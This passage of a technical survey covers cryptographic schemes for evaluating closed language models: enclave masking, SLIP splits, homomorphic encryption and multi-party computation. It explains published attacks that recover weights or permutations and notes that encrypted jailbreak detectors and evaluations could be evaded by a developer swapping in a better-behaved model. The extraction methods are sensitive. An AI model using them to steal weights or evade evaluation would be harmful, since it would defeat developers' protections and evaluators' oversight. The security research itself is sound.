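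In tests on five models with up to 7 billion weights, surrogates were on average 1.01 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, and the enclave did less than 0.1% of the arithmetic, not counting the preparation of the masks. Li and colleagues argued that a layer has too many possible orders to guess, but the ArrowMatch attack later recovered the orders using a public model.

In February 2026 Saini and colleagues described an attack that needs no public model. They began by measuring how much memory and time fresh masks would take on Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which has 8 billion weights in 32 layers. The grid behind each mask takes up 224 MB. Multiplying by it took the enclave over 70 milliseconds, which adds up to more than two seconds per token across all the layers. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds.

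A shortcut reduced this to 3.61 seconds. At the start, the enclave stores a few random vectors n₁, n₂ and so on, ten per layer in most of the tests, along with the prepared product of each with W. It then makes every new mask by mixing them with fresh random coefficients:

m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α₁₀n₁₀.

Mixing the stored products in the same proportions gives mW almost for free.

The masks differ every time, but each is built from only ten random numbers and has to hide an activation of 14,336 numbers. Suppose we work modulo 11 and the store holds only the vector (1, 2, 3). Every mask is then a multiple of it, such as (4, 8, 1) or (5, 10, 4). That makes 11 possible masks instead of 1,331, and in each of them the second number is twice the first. Subtracting twice the first number of a masked activation from the second therefore cancels the mask and leaves the same combination of the real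 activation's numbers. Ten stored vectors leave 14,326 independent combinations of the 14,336 numbers exposed. A low-rank mask on the weights has the same flaw.

Saini and colleagues assumed a malicious adversary who knows the design, controls everything outside the enclave and can choose what goes into it. They also assumed a perfect enclave that leaked nothing through side channels. They recovered the secret orders exactly, using an ordinary single-threaded program.

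| Model | Numbers in each masked activation | Time to recover one layer's secret order |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 minutes |

At 6.2 minutes per layer, recovering all of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours. Only reordering disguised the weights, so anyone who knows the orders can rebuild the model. The rebuilt LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on school maths problems, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

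Unlike the attacks in the previous section, this one would work even if no outsider had ever seen the base model. Storing more vectors doesn't help much, because the attack takes proportionally longer but still succeeds every time. Memory also limits the number of vectors, since a 128 MB enclave can hold at most about 56 per layer of LLaMA-3 8B. Mixing a different random selection of the stored vectors each time only made the attacker collect more samples.

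Saini and colleagues attacked simulations that they call "TLG-like". These drew masks from a small fixed store, whereas Li and colleagues had specified a one-time mask, prepared in advance. Saini and colleagues believe that any version fast enough to use would need such a store, and their timings make this plausible. But they broke only this shortcut, and single-use masks remain as secure as before. They also didn't test an enclave that limits or rejects suspicious inputs.

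The same shortcut undermines a defence against tampering. Soter and TSQP, two of the scaling schemes from the previous section, mix test inputs with known answers into the GPU's work. Soter builds these tests from ten stored vectors, so an adversary can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify its other results.

Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could send the device single-use masks along with their precomputed effects. For LLaMA-3 8B, the effects alone come to 4,096 numbers for each of 32 layers, or about half a megabyte per token. For every token, the server would have to multiply the masks by grids that hold almost a quarter of the model's weights. A developer with that much trusted computing power has less reason to use an untrusted GPU.

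### What SLIP proves

SLIP, the scheme by Refael and colleagues at Microsoft, splits a grid of weights between a trusted server and an untrusted device, so that the two parts add up to the original. It does this with singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a grid as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. For instance, the grid with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a stronger pattern with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a weaker one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The server keeps the strongest patterns, about 50 per grid, and the device gets the rest.

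For each token, the server masks the activation and sends it to the device, which multiplies it by its share of the weights and returns the product. The server then removes the mask's effect, adds the result from its own share and applies the non-linear step.

Refael and colleagues prove that a masked activation is uniformly random and independent of the real one. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, sets out the full argument using a simulator. The simulator receives the model's input and output and the device's share of the weights, and replaces every masked activation with random numbers. A semi-honest device can't tell these numbers from the real masked activations, so it learns nothing from the masked messages. If the masks are truly random and each is used only once, the proof doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve.

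Jain and colleagues also check for wrong results from the device. The server tests each result against k secret random vectors, and a wrong result passes with probability 1/p^k. The vectors never leave the server, whereas in Soter the device receives tests that it could recognise. Slalom uses a similar check, and Tramèr and Boneh put the chance of a wrong result passing anywhere in a 50-layer network at less than 1 in 22 billion.

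### What SLIP assumes

None of this protects the share of the weights that the device holds, which its owner can study for as long as they like. The security theorem therefore requires the split to be "safe", meaning that anyone who can build a good copy from the device's share and queries to the model could build one about as good from queries alone. The five split schemes that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2023 all failed a practical version of this test.

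Neither SLIP paper proves that its splits are safe. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that every language model has a safe split, and Jain and colleagues call the decomposition method a "heuristic". The main evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In the first, Refael and colleagues removed a few patterns from one layer of a language model and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For some types of layer, removing fewer than ten patterns raised perplexity from around 10 into the thousands. The device's share is therefore useless as it stands, but a thief would try to repair it.

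The second experiment tested one such repair. Refael and colleagues fine-tuned the exposed part of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on a public dataset. The model did not recover when the device held between 92% and 97.5% of the weights, but it recovered more easily when the device held more. This is decent evidence that the scheme resists a thief who simply retrains the model. But scrambled-weight schemes had similar results until attackers learned to undo the scrambling before training.

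Refael and colleagues themselves found one unsafe split, in which the server keeps only the strongest pattern. The patterns in a singular value decomposition are at right angles to one another, so the device can work out the missing pattern's direction from all the others. In the example above, the device's pattern is made from (1, −1), so the missing one must be made from (1, 1), and only its strength is unknown. Keeping more patterns on the server stops this calculation, but there is no proof that keeping 50 is enough.

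The 2024 design also leaves some layers entirely on the device, and the server sends the activation unmasked before each of those layers. The simulator in the 2024 proof accounts for the masked messages and the final output, but not for these unmasked activations. Jain and colleagues' version masks the input to every layer after the first, which closes the gap in the proof but requires more masks.

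The masks take a lot of computation in SLIP too. Refael and colleagues estimated that the server would do only 1.5% of the operations on a simplified Llama 2, with 70 of its 224 layers split. But they assumed that each mask is built from 50 sampled noise vectors. A fresh mask for every token would require a full-sized multiplication in each split layer, which would raise the server's share to about a third. If the noise vectors come from a fixed store, the masks are no longer uniformly random and the theorem doesn't apply. Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the systems that mask activations, but they didn't attack it.

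SLIP would suit an outside evaluation poorly even if its splits were safe. The server receives every input unmasked, so a developer running it would see the evaluator's tests. An evaluator running the device would see only random numbers in place of the masked activations, which deeper access is supposed to provide.

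## Homomorphic encryption

Masks like SLIP's must be removed before every non-linear step, so a trusted machine has to take part in every layer. With homomorphic encryption, the owner of some numbers encrypts them once, and another party does all of the model's computation on the ciphertexts (the encrypted numbers) without decrypting them. Such systems have many provable guarantees, but these mostly concern the evaluator's prompt rather than the developer's weights.

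### Arithmetic on ciphertexts

Suppose all arithmetic wraps round at 1,000 and the secret key is 123. To encrypt the number 2, the key's owner multiplies it by 100, then picks a random number, say 45, and a small error, say 3. The ciphertext is the pair

(45, 45·123 + 200 + 3) = (45, 738).

To decrypt it, the owner subtracts 45·123 from the second number. This leaves 203, which rounds to 200 and gives back 2. The error, usually called noise, makes this an example of learning with errors (LWE), though real keys have thousands of secret numbers instead of one.

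Encrypting 3 in the same way, with the random number 81 and the error 4, gives (81, 267). A host without the key can now apply the weights 3 and 1, which are the first column of the small grid W from earlier:

3·(45, 738) + 1·(81, 267) = (216, 481).

The owner subtracts 216·123, gets 913 and reads off 9, which is 3·2 + 1·3. The noise has grown from 3 and 4 to 13. If the noise passed 50, the result would round to the wrong answer.

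Attention also multiplies activations by one another, so the host has to multiply two ciphertexts. If they hide the messages m₁ and m₂ with errors e₁ and e₂, the product, scaled back down by 100, hides

100m₁m₂ + m₁e₂ + m₂e₁ + e₁e₂/100.

For 2 and 3, this is about 617, which is 6 with noise of 17. The host needs a larger modulus so that the product fits, and extra "evaluation keys" that the owner publishes.

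Most encrypted language models use CKKS, a 2017 scheme that treats the noise as a rounding error and packs up to 32,768 numbers into one ciphertext. Its security depends on ring-LWE, a version of LWE in which the random numbers are the coefficients of polynomials. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, estimate that the best known attack on their settings would take 2^140.8 operations, and claim security only against ordinary computers. Anthropic's quantum results on structured lattices make that limit more important. The fixed n of 256 that partly protects US encryption standards does not help here, because ring-LWE has a single component and encrypted language models typically use n = 65,536.

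### Bootstrapping

Each multiplication in CKKS uses up one "level" of the ciphertext, and a ciphertext with no levels left can't be multiplied again. Kanpak and Unat's settings allow 13 levels, far fewer than a language model needs. Craig Gentry solved this problem in 2009 with a method called bootstrapping, as *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) recounts. The key's owner publishes an encrypted copy of the secret key. When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the host uses this encrypted key to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a fresh ciphertext of the same number without revealing the number to the host.

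Bootstrapping requires another assumption, circular security, which is that publishing a key encrypted under itself is safe. Bootstrapping is also slow. Kanpak and Unat measured 368 milliseconds per bootstrap on an Nvidia H100 data-centre graphics chip, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication takes.

### Polynomials in place of softmax

With only addition and multiplication, the host can evaluate polynomials but not the exponentials, divisions and square roots in a language model. Designers replace each of these with a polynomial that is accurate over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates e^x well near zero. At x = 0.1 it gives 1.105, which is correct to three decimal places, but at x = −5 it gives 8.5 instead of 0.007. A wider range requires a polynomial of higher degree, which uses more levels.

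Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…*, built Themis, which runs Meta's Llama-3-8B. They measured the range of values in each of the model's 32 layers on sample text and widened each range by a fifth. This does not guarantee that the values for every prompt stay within range, and evaluators often use deliberately strange prompts.

Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, is particularly awkward. Themis shrinks the scores until the exponential is easy to approximate, and then undoes each halving with the identity

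softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ².

For the scores (1, 0), softmax gives (0.73, 0.27). Squaring these values and dividing each square by the sum of the squares gives (0.88, 0.12), which is the softmax of (2, 0). Most layers need two rounds of this, and the last layer needs five.

In an unencrypted test on 1,016 tokens, the polynomials raised the model's perplexity only from 12.67 to 12.79. Fan and colleagues do not report perplexity for the encrypted model, but it produced the expected next token in all three runs on one prompt.

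Other designs avoid some of the polynomials. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) switches to a second encryption scheme for some functions and looks up the answers in encrypted tables. *ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself, using one whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 and replacing softmax with a simpler function. This made the matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast, but an evaluator who wants to know how a company's deployed model behaves can't test a different one in its place.

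### Encrypting the prompt

In the usual arrangement, the evaluator holds the key and encrypts its prompt, and the developer runs its unencrypted weights on the encrypted prompt, so it never sees the tests. Kanpak and Unat prove this with a simulator that encrypts zeros in place of the prompt. A developer who could tell the encrypted zeros from the encrypted prompt could break the CKKS encryption scheme.

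The proof assumes a semi-honest developer. A dishonest one could run a better-behaved model instead, and the encryption alone would not reveal the switch. The developer also can't read the evaluator's queries. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server can't detect jailbreaks in encrypted prompts. The server also can't recognise queries designed to extract the model's weights, though it can still count how many queries it receives.

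The weights never leave the developer's machines in this arrangement, but the evaluator may still learn about them from the ciphertexts it gets back. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and say they do not protect them. The ROSETTA and ENSI papers claim that the weights stay secret from a semi-honest client. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for generating text, makes the same claim and bases it on the security of CKKS. But CKKS hides numbers only from people who don't have the key, and here the evaluator has it.

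### Circuit privacy

In the earlier example, the evaluator encrypted 2 and 3 and got back 9. If it doesn't know the weights w₁ and w₂, this tells it that 2w₁ + 3w₂ = 9, which many pairs of weights would satisfy. But when it decrypts the result, it also sees noise of 13, and it knows that the original errors were 3 and 4. That gives it a second equation:

2w₁ + 3w₂ = 9
3w₁ + 4w₂ = 13

The only solution is w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, so the evaluator has learned both weights from an answer that should have revealed only a combination of them. Noise in a real system is harder to interpret because rounding and bootstrapping add their own errors, but it still carries information. *HE-OFT* (2026), which describes a system for joint fine-tuning, notes that the error in a CKKS result depends on the values used in the computation. *mmFHE* (2026), on encrypted radar sensing, warns that noise can also vary with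 the path a computation takes.

Circuit privacy is the property that a returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation except its result, even to the holder of the key. More precisely, for any input x and any two computations f and g with f(x) = g(x),

Eval(f, Enc(x)) ≈ Eval(g, Enc(x)).

Here Enc encrypts x, Eval runs a computation on the ciphertext, and ≈ means that no efficient program can distinguish the two results, even with the key. If f and g are the same model with different weights, the evaluator can't tell which weights the developer used unless the answers differ.

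The usual way to get circuit privacy is noise flooding. Before returning a result, the developer adds a fresh encryption of zero whose noise is far larger than the noise left by the computation. Keeping the answer recoverable then requires larger numbers, which slows the arithmetic. The developer also has to plan for repeated queries. In HE-OFT, a client that repeats a query gets the same underlying ciphertext with fresh noise each time, and could average much of that noise away.

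CKKS noise can also leak the evaluator's data to the developer. In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that someone who sees both a CKKS ciphertext and its decrypted value can recover the secret key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) explains that the standard remedy is to add noise to decrypted values before releasing them, but that this can fail if the settings were chosen for a different computation. An evaluator that sent raw decrypted scores back to the developer, perhaps to support a finding, could therefore expose all its prompts. Kanpak and Unat avoid this attack because their client never returns a decrypted result.

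Circuit privacy does not limit what the answer itself reveals. In most systems for generating encrypted text, the client decrypts a full set of logits for each token, chooses the token and sends it back encrypted. Carlini and colleagues calculated a model's last layer from full logits. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a protocol that reveals more, because the client decrypts values inside the model, computes the non-linear steps exactly and encrypts the results again. That model's weights are public, but using the protocol with a closed model would reveal its activations to the client.

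### Encrypting the weights

A developer that wants to run its model on someone else's machines can encrypt the weights instead and give the ciphertexts to the host. The same key decrypts the weights and the answers, so the developer can't give it to the host or the evaluator. The developer has to decrypt every answer and pass it on, so it takes part in every query and sees every answer. It must also check that it is decrypting an answer, because a malicious host might send one of the encrypted weights instead.

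Several parties can split the decryption key so that none can decrypt alone. In HE-OFT, a group of clients fine-tunes a model whose new parameters stay encrypted throughout. A quorum of the clients converts each answer so that only the client who asked can read it. The parameters stay secret only as long as no quorum colludes.

Encrypting the weights requires more computation, because each multiplication by a known weight becomes a multiplication of two ciphertexts. The weights also take up much more space. In Cachemir, encoding Llama-3-8B's weights for encrypted arithmetic, without encrypting them, takes hundreds of gigabytes, compared with about 16 in the usual format. A ciphertext is a pair of such encodings, so encrypting the weights would roughly double the space required.

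### Measured costs

Published timings for language models mostly come from the less computationally demanding arrangement, with unencrypted weights. Fan and colleagues found that Themis was 4.51 times as fast as THOR, a 2025 system that they adapted from the much smaller model BERT. Themis was faster largely because it reuses the encoded weights instead of preparing them repeatedly. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported a program for dividing encrypted computations among several graphics chips. It was nearly four times as fast as Themis on a single chip.

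| System | Task | Hardware | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR, adapted | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 1,651.9 s | Fan and colleagues |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 s | Fan and colleagues |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s | You and colleagues |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | You and colleagues |
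| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B writes one token | One A100 | 97 s | Yu and colleagues |
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small writes one token | One H100 | 544 s | Kanpak and Unat |

An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read all of Llama-3-8B's weights in about 5 milliseconds. Including the arithmetic, an ordinary run over 128 tokens should take roughly 10 milliseconds. By that rough estimate, TurboFHE on one chip is about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference, and Themis is nearly 40,000 times slower. The gap is similar for text generation. In tests by Saini and colleagues, an unprotected LLaMA-3 8B produced 240 tokens per second, about 23,000 times as many as Cachemir, though on different hardware. ROSETTA is 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir.

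AR-HE, Kanpak and Unat's system, looks much worse, since its model, GPT-2 small, has less than a sixtieth as many weights as Llama-3-8B. It also needs 4,630 seconds to process the prompt before it writes anything. Unlike the other systems, it generates all the text on the server, which chooses each token without learning what it is. The client can go offline until the text is finished, and it receives tokens but no logits. Letting the client choose the tokens would save only 2.2% of the server's time, because most of the 544 seconds goes on 1,072 bootstraps. You et al. got a bootstrap down to 18.8 milliseconds on the same type of chip, about a twentieth of the time it takes in AR-HE. The settings differ, but much of AR-HE's running time probably comes from its software rather than the task.

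Kanpak and Unat ran AR-HE with random weights, which does not affect the timing. On nanoGPT, a small test model, AR-HE chose the same tokens as an unencrypted copy for 12 of 13 prompt lengths. The choices can differ when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal scores. They have not run larger models, but their formula predicts 15,668 bootstraps per token for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, which would take at least 1.6 hours on one H100 at their speed.

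Researchers have also designed dedicated chips for homomorphic encryption, including CraterLake and ARK in 2022 and Cinnamon in 2025, although some designs exist only in simulation. All the timings in the table come from graphics chips. To match ordinary inference, a dedicated chip would have to do encrypted arithmetic about 10,000 times as fast as an H100 running TurboFHE.

Some evaluations could be practical even at current speeds. Goyal and colleagues used up to 3,000 transcripts per model to train their lie detectors. If each transcript were 128 tokens long, one H100 running TurboFHE could process all 3,000 with Llama-3-8B in a little over three days. By contrast, generating one 200-token answer with Cachemir would take more than five hours.

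### Interpretability and fine-tuning

Min and colleagues have shown that some analyses of a model's internals work under encryption. They ran two existing jailbreak detectors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct while the prompts stayed encrypted. JBShield checks whether the activations at the prompt's last token point in directions associated with harmful requests and jailbreaks. GradSafe computes gradients, which show how the weights would have to change for the model to comply with the request, and compares them with gradients from known harmful prompts.

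Across these detectors and a third that reads only the prompt, the encrypted decisions matched the unencrypted ones in 99.7% of cases. JBShield needed about 5 GiB of extra memory and GradSafe about 110 GiB. Neither was much use as a defence, since attacks succeeded 11.0% of the time with no detector, 11.0% with JBShield and 10.8% with GradSafe. The high agreement between encrypted and unencrypted decisions suggests that the detectors, not the encryption, are responsible for this poor performance.

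An evaluator could use a similar set-up to run a probe on encrypted activations and decrypt only the probe's output. The evaluator would have to either show the developer the probe or encrypt it too, which would take more computation. This approach would suit an audit with a fixed question. But a researcher exploring how a model works needs to see the activations themselves, and decrypted activations reveal as much about the weights as activations that were never encrypted.

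Fine-tuning is harder because the first update mixes encrypted data into the weights. Min and colleagues explain that the weights then become ciphertexts, every later step takes more computation, and approximation errors can build up. GradSafe avoids this by computing gradients without applying them. *ReBoot* (2025) trains neural networks under CKKS, and HE-OFT fine-tunes a model that answers each query with a single label, but neither produces a text generator like Llama-3-8B. If an evaluator fine-tuned a closed model on its own encrypted data, the changed weights would be encrypted under the evaluator's key, so the developer would be storing a version of its model that only the evaluator could decrypt.

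## Secure multi-party computation and its faster variants

With homomorphic encryption, one machine does all the work on ciphertexts, which makes every multiplication slow. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) replaces most of that work with ordinary arithmetic on random-looking numbers that two or more parties hold and exchange. In an outside evaluation, the developer would supply the weights and the evaluator would supply the tests, and the basic protocols provably protect both. But exchanging messages takes a lot of time, and designers have saved some of it by revealing values that must stay hidden for the security proofs to hold.

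### Arithmetic on shares

Additive secret sharing, which split a weight between two hosts in an earlier example, also lets the parties compute on their shares. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 100 and the evaluator's inputs are 1 and 2. The evaluator splits the 1 into a random share of 40, which it keeps, and 61, which it sends to the developer. It likewise splits the 2 into 75, which it keeps, and 27, which it sends.

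If both parties knew the weights 3 and 1, which form the first column of the small grid W from earlier, each could apply them to its own shares:

evaluator: 3·40 + 75 = 195, or 95
developer: 3·61 + 27 = 210, or 10

The two results add up to 105, which wraps round to 5, the correct value of 3·1 + 1·2. The parties don't have to exchange any messages for this.

But the evaluator must not know the weights, so it can't compute the 95 on its own. *Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses homomorphic encryption for this step. The developer encrypts its weights once and sends them to the evaluator. The evaluator multiplies them by its shares, subtracts a random number such as 20, and returns the encrypted result. The developer decrypts it to get 75, adds its own 10 and holds 85, while the evaluator holds the 20. Together these again make 5. The evaluator also keeps the encrypted weights on its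 disk for later queries, so they stay secret only as long as nobody breaks the encryption.

Another method uses random numbers prepared in advance, called Beaver triples. Each triple consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, and each party holds only shares of all three. To multiply a secret weight x by a secret activation y, the parties reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which are uniformly random because a and b are. Then

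xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de,

and each party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. With x = 3, y = 2, a = 8 and b = 5, the parties reveal −5 and −3, and the formula gives 40 − 25 − 24 + 15 = 6. Every multiplication needs a fresh triple. Some systems rely on a trusted third party, known as a dealer, to produce them.

### Why non-linear functions take so long

Shares work well for sums and products, but a non-linear step such as replacing negative numbers with zero depends on whether a number is negative. If the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for negative ones, −2 is stored as 98, which the parties might hold as 30 and 68. Neither share shows the sign, and the parties must not reveal the sign to each other.

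The fastest current systems use function secret sharing. A dealer picks a random mask, say 30, and gives each party a share of it and a key. The parties add the mask to their hidden number and reveal the sum. If the hidden number is 98, which represents −2, the sum modulo 100 is 28. The hidden number is negative exactly when the sum lies between 80 and 99 or between 0 and 29. The two keys contain this test in a form that neither party can read. When the parties apply their keys to the 28, each gets a random-looking bit, and the bits differ if the hidden number is negative. Neither party learns the answer, but both can continue computing with it.

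Language models use smoother functions than this one. Designers usually divide such a function into intervals and approximate it with a simple polynomial on each. The parties then have to select the right interval without learning which one it is, and multiply several times. Some early systems used much cruder replacements. MPCFormer (2022) replaced both softmax and the smooth activation function with quadratic formulas, and BERT's score on a sentence-similarity task fell from 89.1% to 80.3%, according to the 2025 survey by Li and colleagues. They warn that text generation may be more sensitive to such errors than classification, because one bad token can make the ones after it wrong too. They cite an example from the public review of PUMA, a 2023 system, which responded to the question "What is the largest animal?" with fragments about sedition.

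Rounding also takes extra work. Because the parties store fractions as whole numbers, each multiplication adds digits that they have to cut off. Cutting the last digit from 12 leaves 1, but if the parties hold 12 as 5 and 7 and each cuts its own last digit, they are left with 0 and 0, which add up to 0. Many protocols accept an occasional error of one in the last place because it hardly affects the model's answers.

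A linear layer takes about two rounds of messages, while a non-linear function usually takes dozens. Suppose a model has 32 layers with three non-linear steps each, each step takes 30 rounds, and each round trip takes 4 milliseconds. The parties would spend 11.5 seconds waiting for messages to travel, however fast their computers were. In several older systems, non-linear functions accounted for 60% to 90% of the total overhead.

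### Running times and traffic

The first four rows of the table come from the 2025 survey, which gives times for ordinary processors. The last row comes from *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), which used one graphics chip per party. The inputs and networks also differ, so the table shows the rough scale of the running times rather than a ranking.

| System | Who computes | Model | Time | Data |
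|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron (2022) | Two parties | BERT-base | 475 s | 281 GB of traffic |
| PUMA (2023) | Three parties | LLaMA-7B | 200 s | 1.8 GB of traffic |
| BumbleBee (2023) | Two parties | LLaMA-7B | 832 s | 6.8 GB of traffic |
| SIGMA (2023) | Two parties and a dealer | LLaMA2-7B | 27 s | 12.4 GB of traffic |
| FuseFSS (2026) | Two parties and a dealer | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | 10.6 s | 160 GB of keys |

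FuseFSS is about 1,000 times slower than an ordinary run, while the fastest homomorphic encryption on a single chip is about 10,000 times slower. Non-linear functions and rounding no longer take up most of the running time. On BERT-base, their share fell from 56% in SIGMA to 42% in FuseFSS.

The keys for a 64-token prompt take up 160 GB, about ten times the size of the model. The parties can use each mask only once, so every number at every non-linear step needs its own keys, and each new prompt needs a new set. An evaluator with 3,000 such prompts would need about nine hours of computing and 480 terabytes of keys.

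If a key's size depended on the mask, it could leak information, so Ma and colleagues pad every key to a fixed form. In their test of one activation function, the padding raised the time per step from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

Distance also adds to the running time. Ma and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds for BERT-base on their own machines but estimated 9.9 seconds over a wide-area connection with a 4-millisecond delay. An evaluator and a developer in different cities would be using a wide-area connection.

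In FuseFSS, Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise, because they aim to hide the user's prompt. Their method for non-linear functions also works when the weights are split into secret shares, but the linear layers would then take more work. The two parties must not collude, and they need a dealer they both trust, because a dealer who showed the masks to one party would expose everything. PUMA's method has no dealer but requires a third party throughout, and any two of the three could pool their shares and read all the secrets.

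### What the semi-honest guarantee covers

Nimbus and similar two-party systems guarantee that a semi-honest client learns only the model's architecture and the result, while the server learns nothing about the client's input. The proof uses a simulator of the kind described earlier. During the computation, the client receives only random shares and ciphertexts, so a program without access to the weights can fabricate everything the client sees.

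This is close to what both sides of an evaluation want, except that the evaluator can't see the activations, because they exist only as shares. As with encrypted activations, the parties could run a probe on the shares and reveal only its result. If they revealed any activations, the proof would not cover what those activations leak.

To reduce misuse when nobody can read the queries, Ma and colleagues suggest access controls, rate limits, and checks on the final outputs.

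### Clients that break the rules

Suppose an activation of 5 is split into two shares that add up to 5 modulo 100, with the evaluator holding 95 and the developer holding 10. If the evaluator pretends its share is 97, the activation becomes 7. The developer can't tell, because 97 looks just as random as 95 would. A malicious evaluator can therefore shift any activation by any amount without knowing its value, and then see how the final answer changes.

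*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) turned this into an attack on protocols that use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and MPC for the rest. A client can shift activations to make the non-linear steps behave like linear ones, which reduces the whole network to a set of linear equations in its weights. The attack recovered networks of up to ten layers from their logits, using about one query for every ten weights for models with ten output classes.

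Chen and Fan (2022), in *SEEK*, showed that hiding the logits doesn't prevent such attacks. A malicious client that received only a class label for each picture, such as "dog", recovered the 11.7 million weights of the image classifier ResNet-18 with an average error below 0.03%. The attack took 45.8 queries per weight, or more than 500 million in total, so a strict query limit would stop it. Making the network deeper doesn't help, because the client can shift the values inside the network and examine each layer separately. An attacker who could alter only the model's input would have to infer all the layers together from the final answer.

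An ordinary service that computes on unprotected inputs doesn't have this weakness. Chen and Fan list an earlier attack on such services that needed about 200 queries per weight, had access to logits, and reached only four layers. A protocol that is secure against semi-honest clients can therefore make a model easier to steal for a client who deviates from the protocol. Chen and Fan say that shuffling the activations would make their attack harder only by a constant factor.

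The usual remedy is to attach a secret tag to every shared value. If the developer's secret key is 7, the activation 5 gets the tag 35, which the parties also hold as shares. A client who shifts the activation by 2 must also shift the tag by 14, and can do so only by guessing the key. If the range of possible keys is large enough, the guess almost always fails and the developer stops the computation.

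Muse includes a defence of this kind. It was 13.4 to 21 times as fast as earlier protocols that resisted malicious clients, and sent 2 to 3.6 times less data. It still needs more computation and communication than a semi-honest protocol. Chen and Fan called the overhead of such defences significant, although they thought the gap was closing. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues went further in *SIMC*, promising protection "at semi-honest cost" in the title. The attacks by Lehmkuhl and by Chen and Fan were on image classifiers. For language models, Ma and colleagues leave malicious parties to future work, and mention SHARK, a 2025 system that uses function secret sharing to defend against them.

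Fully homomorphic encryption with bootstrapping also avoids these attacks. The client only sends its input and receives an answer, so it never handles intermediate activations that it could shift.

### Shuffled activations

Some designers stopped protecting the non-linear functions because they took so long to compute securely. Their protocols keep the linear layers secret but send the activations to the client, which applies the non-linear function in plaintext and secret-shares the result again. This takes two rounds of messages however complicated the function is, and it made secure inference tens of times faster.

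A client who sees the activations on both sides of a linear layer can solve for its weights. Some protocols, such as *PermLLM* (2024), therefore shuffle the activations into a random order before revealing them. A function that treats each number separately still gives the same results, in the shuffled order, and softmax needs only the numbers within each row to stay together. A vector of 100 numbers has more than 10^157 possible orders, and most layers are several times wider. *PermLLM* acknowledges that the method has no information-theoretic proof, but argues that the chance of guessing the right order is negligible.

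In May 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues recovered the weights of two small language models despite the shuffling (*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*). Their adversary was a semi-honest client that knew the architecture and chose the prompts. It received the final probabilities and every linear layer's activations, shuffled into a new order each time.

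| Model | Queries | Perplexity of the original | Perplexity of the copy | Copy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 32,768 | 31.81 | 44.46 | 32.43 |
| GPT-2 | About 49,000 | 21.11 | 47.92 | 21.15 |

Before the further training, which took at most six minutes, the recovered weights mostly differed from the real ones by 0.0001 to 0.01, ignoring their order. Li and colleagues estimated that the queries cost about one dollar, based on commercial prices for very short answers. A service that ran secure computation would probably have to charge much more.

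The attack works because shuffling moves the numbers without changing them. Suppose a client sees (0.45, 0.91, −0.20) and later (−0.20, 0.45, 0.91), and the two activations were almost identical before the shuffling. The client doesn't know the original order, but it can match each number in the first observation to its counterpart in the second. It can therefore put many observations in the same order and solve the linear equations for the weights. The rows and columns of the recovered weights are rearranged, but this doesn't change the network's answers.

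Someone who can only enter tokens can't normally produce activations that differ very slightly, but here small rounding errors in the secure arithmetic created such differences. At the usual precision, Li and colleagues matched over 99% of the numbers in each layer they examined.

The original security proof stops applying once the protocol reveals the shuffled activations. A simulator can fabricate random shares without knowing the weights, but not shuffled activations, which contain the model's real internal values. The proof still covers the linear layers on their own, but it no longer shows that the client learns only the architecture and the result. The designers relied instead on the number of possible orders of the activations. They counted the orders correctly, but Li and colleagues' attack succeeded without finding the true one.

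The largest model they attacked, GPT-2, has about 124 million weights. They expect the recovered weights to become less accurate as models grow, so the result doesn't show that a client could copy a frontier model this way. But a developer that relied on shuffling the activations would still depend on the model's size for protection, just as if it released them unshuffled.

### STIP and the evaluator's prompts

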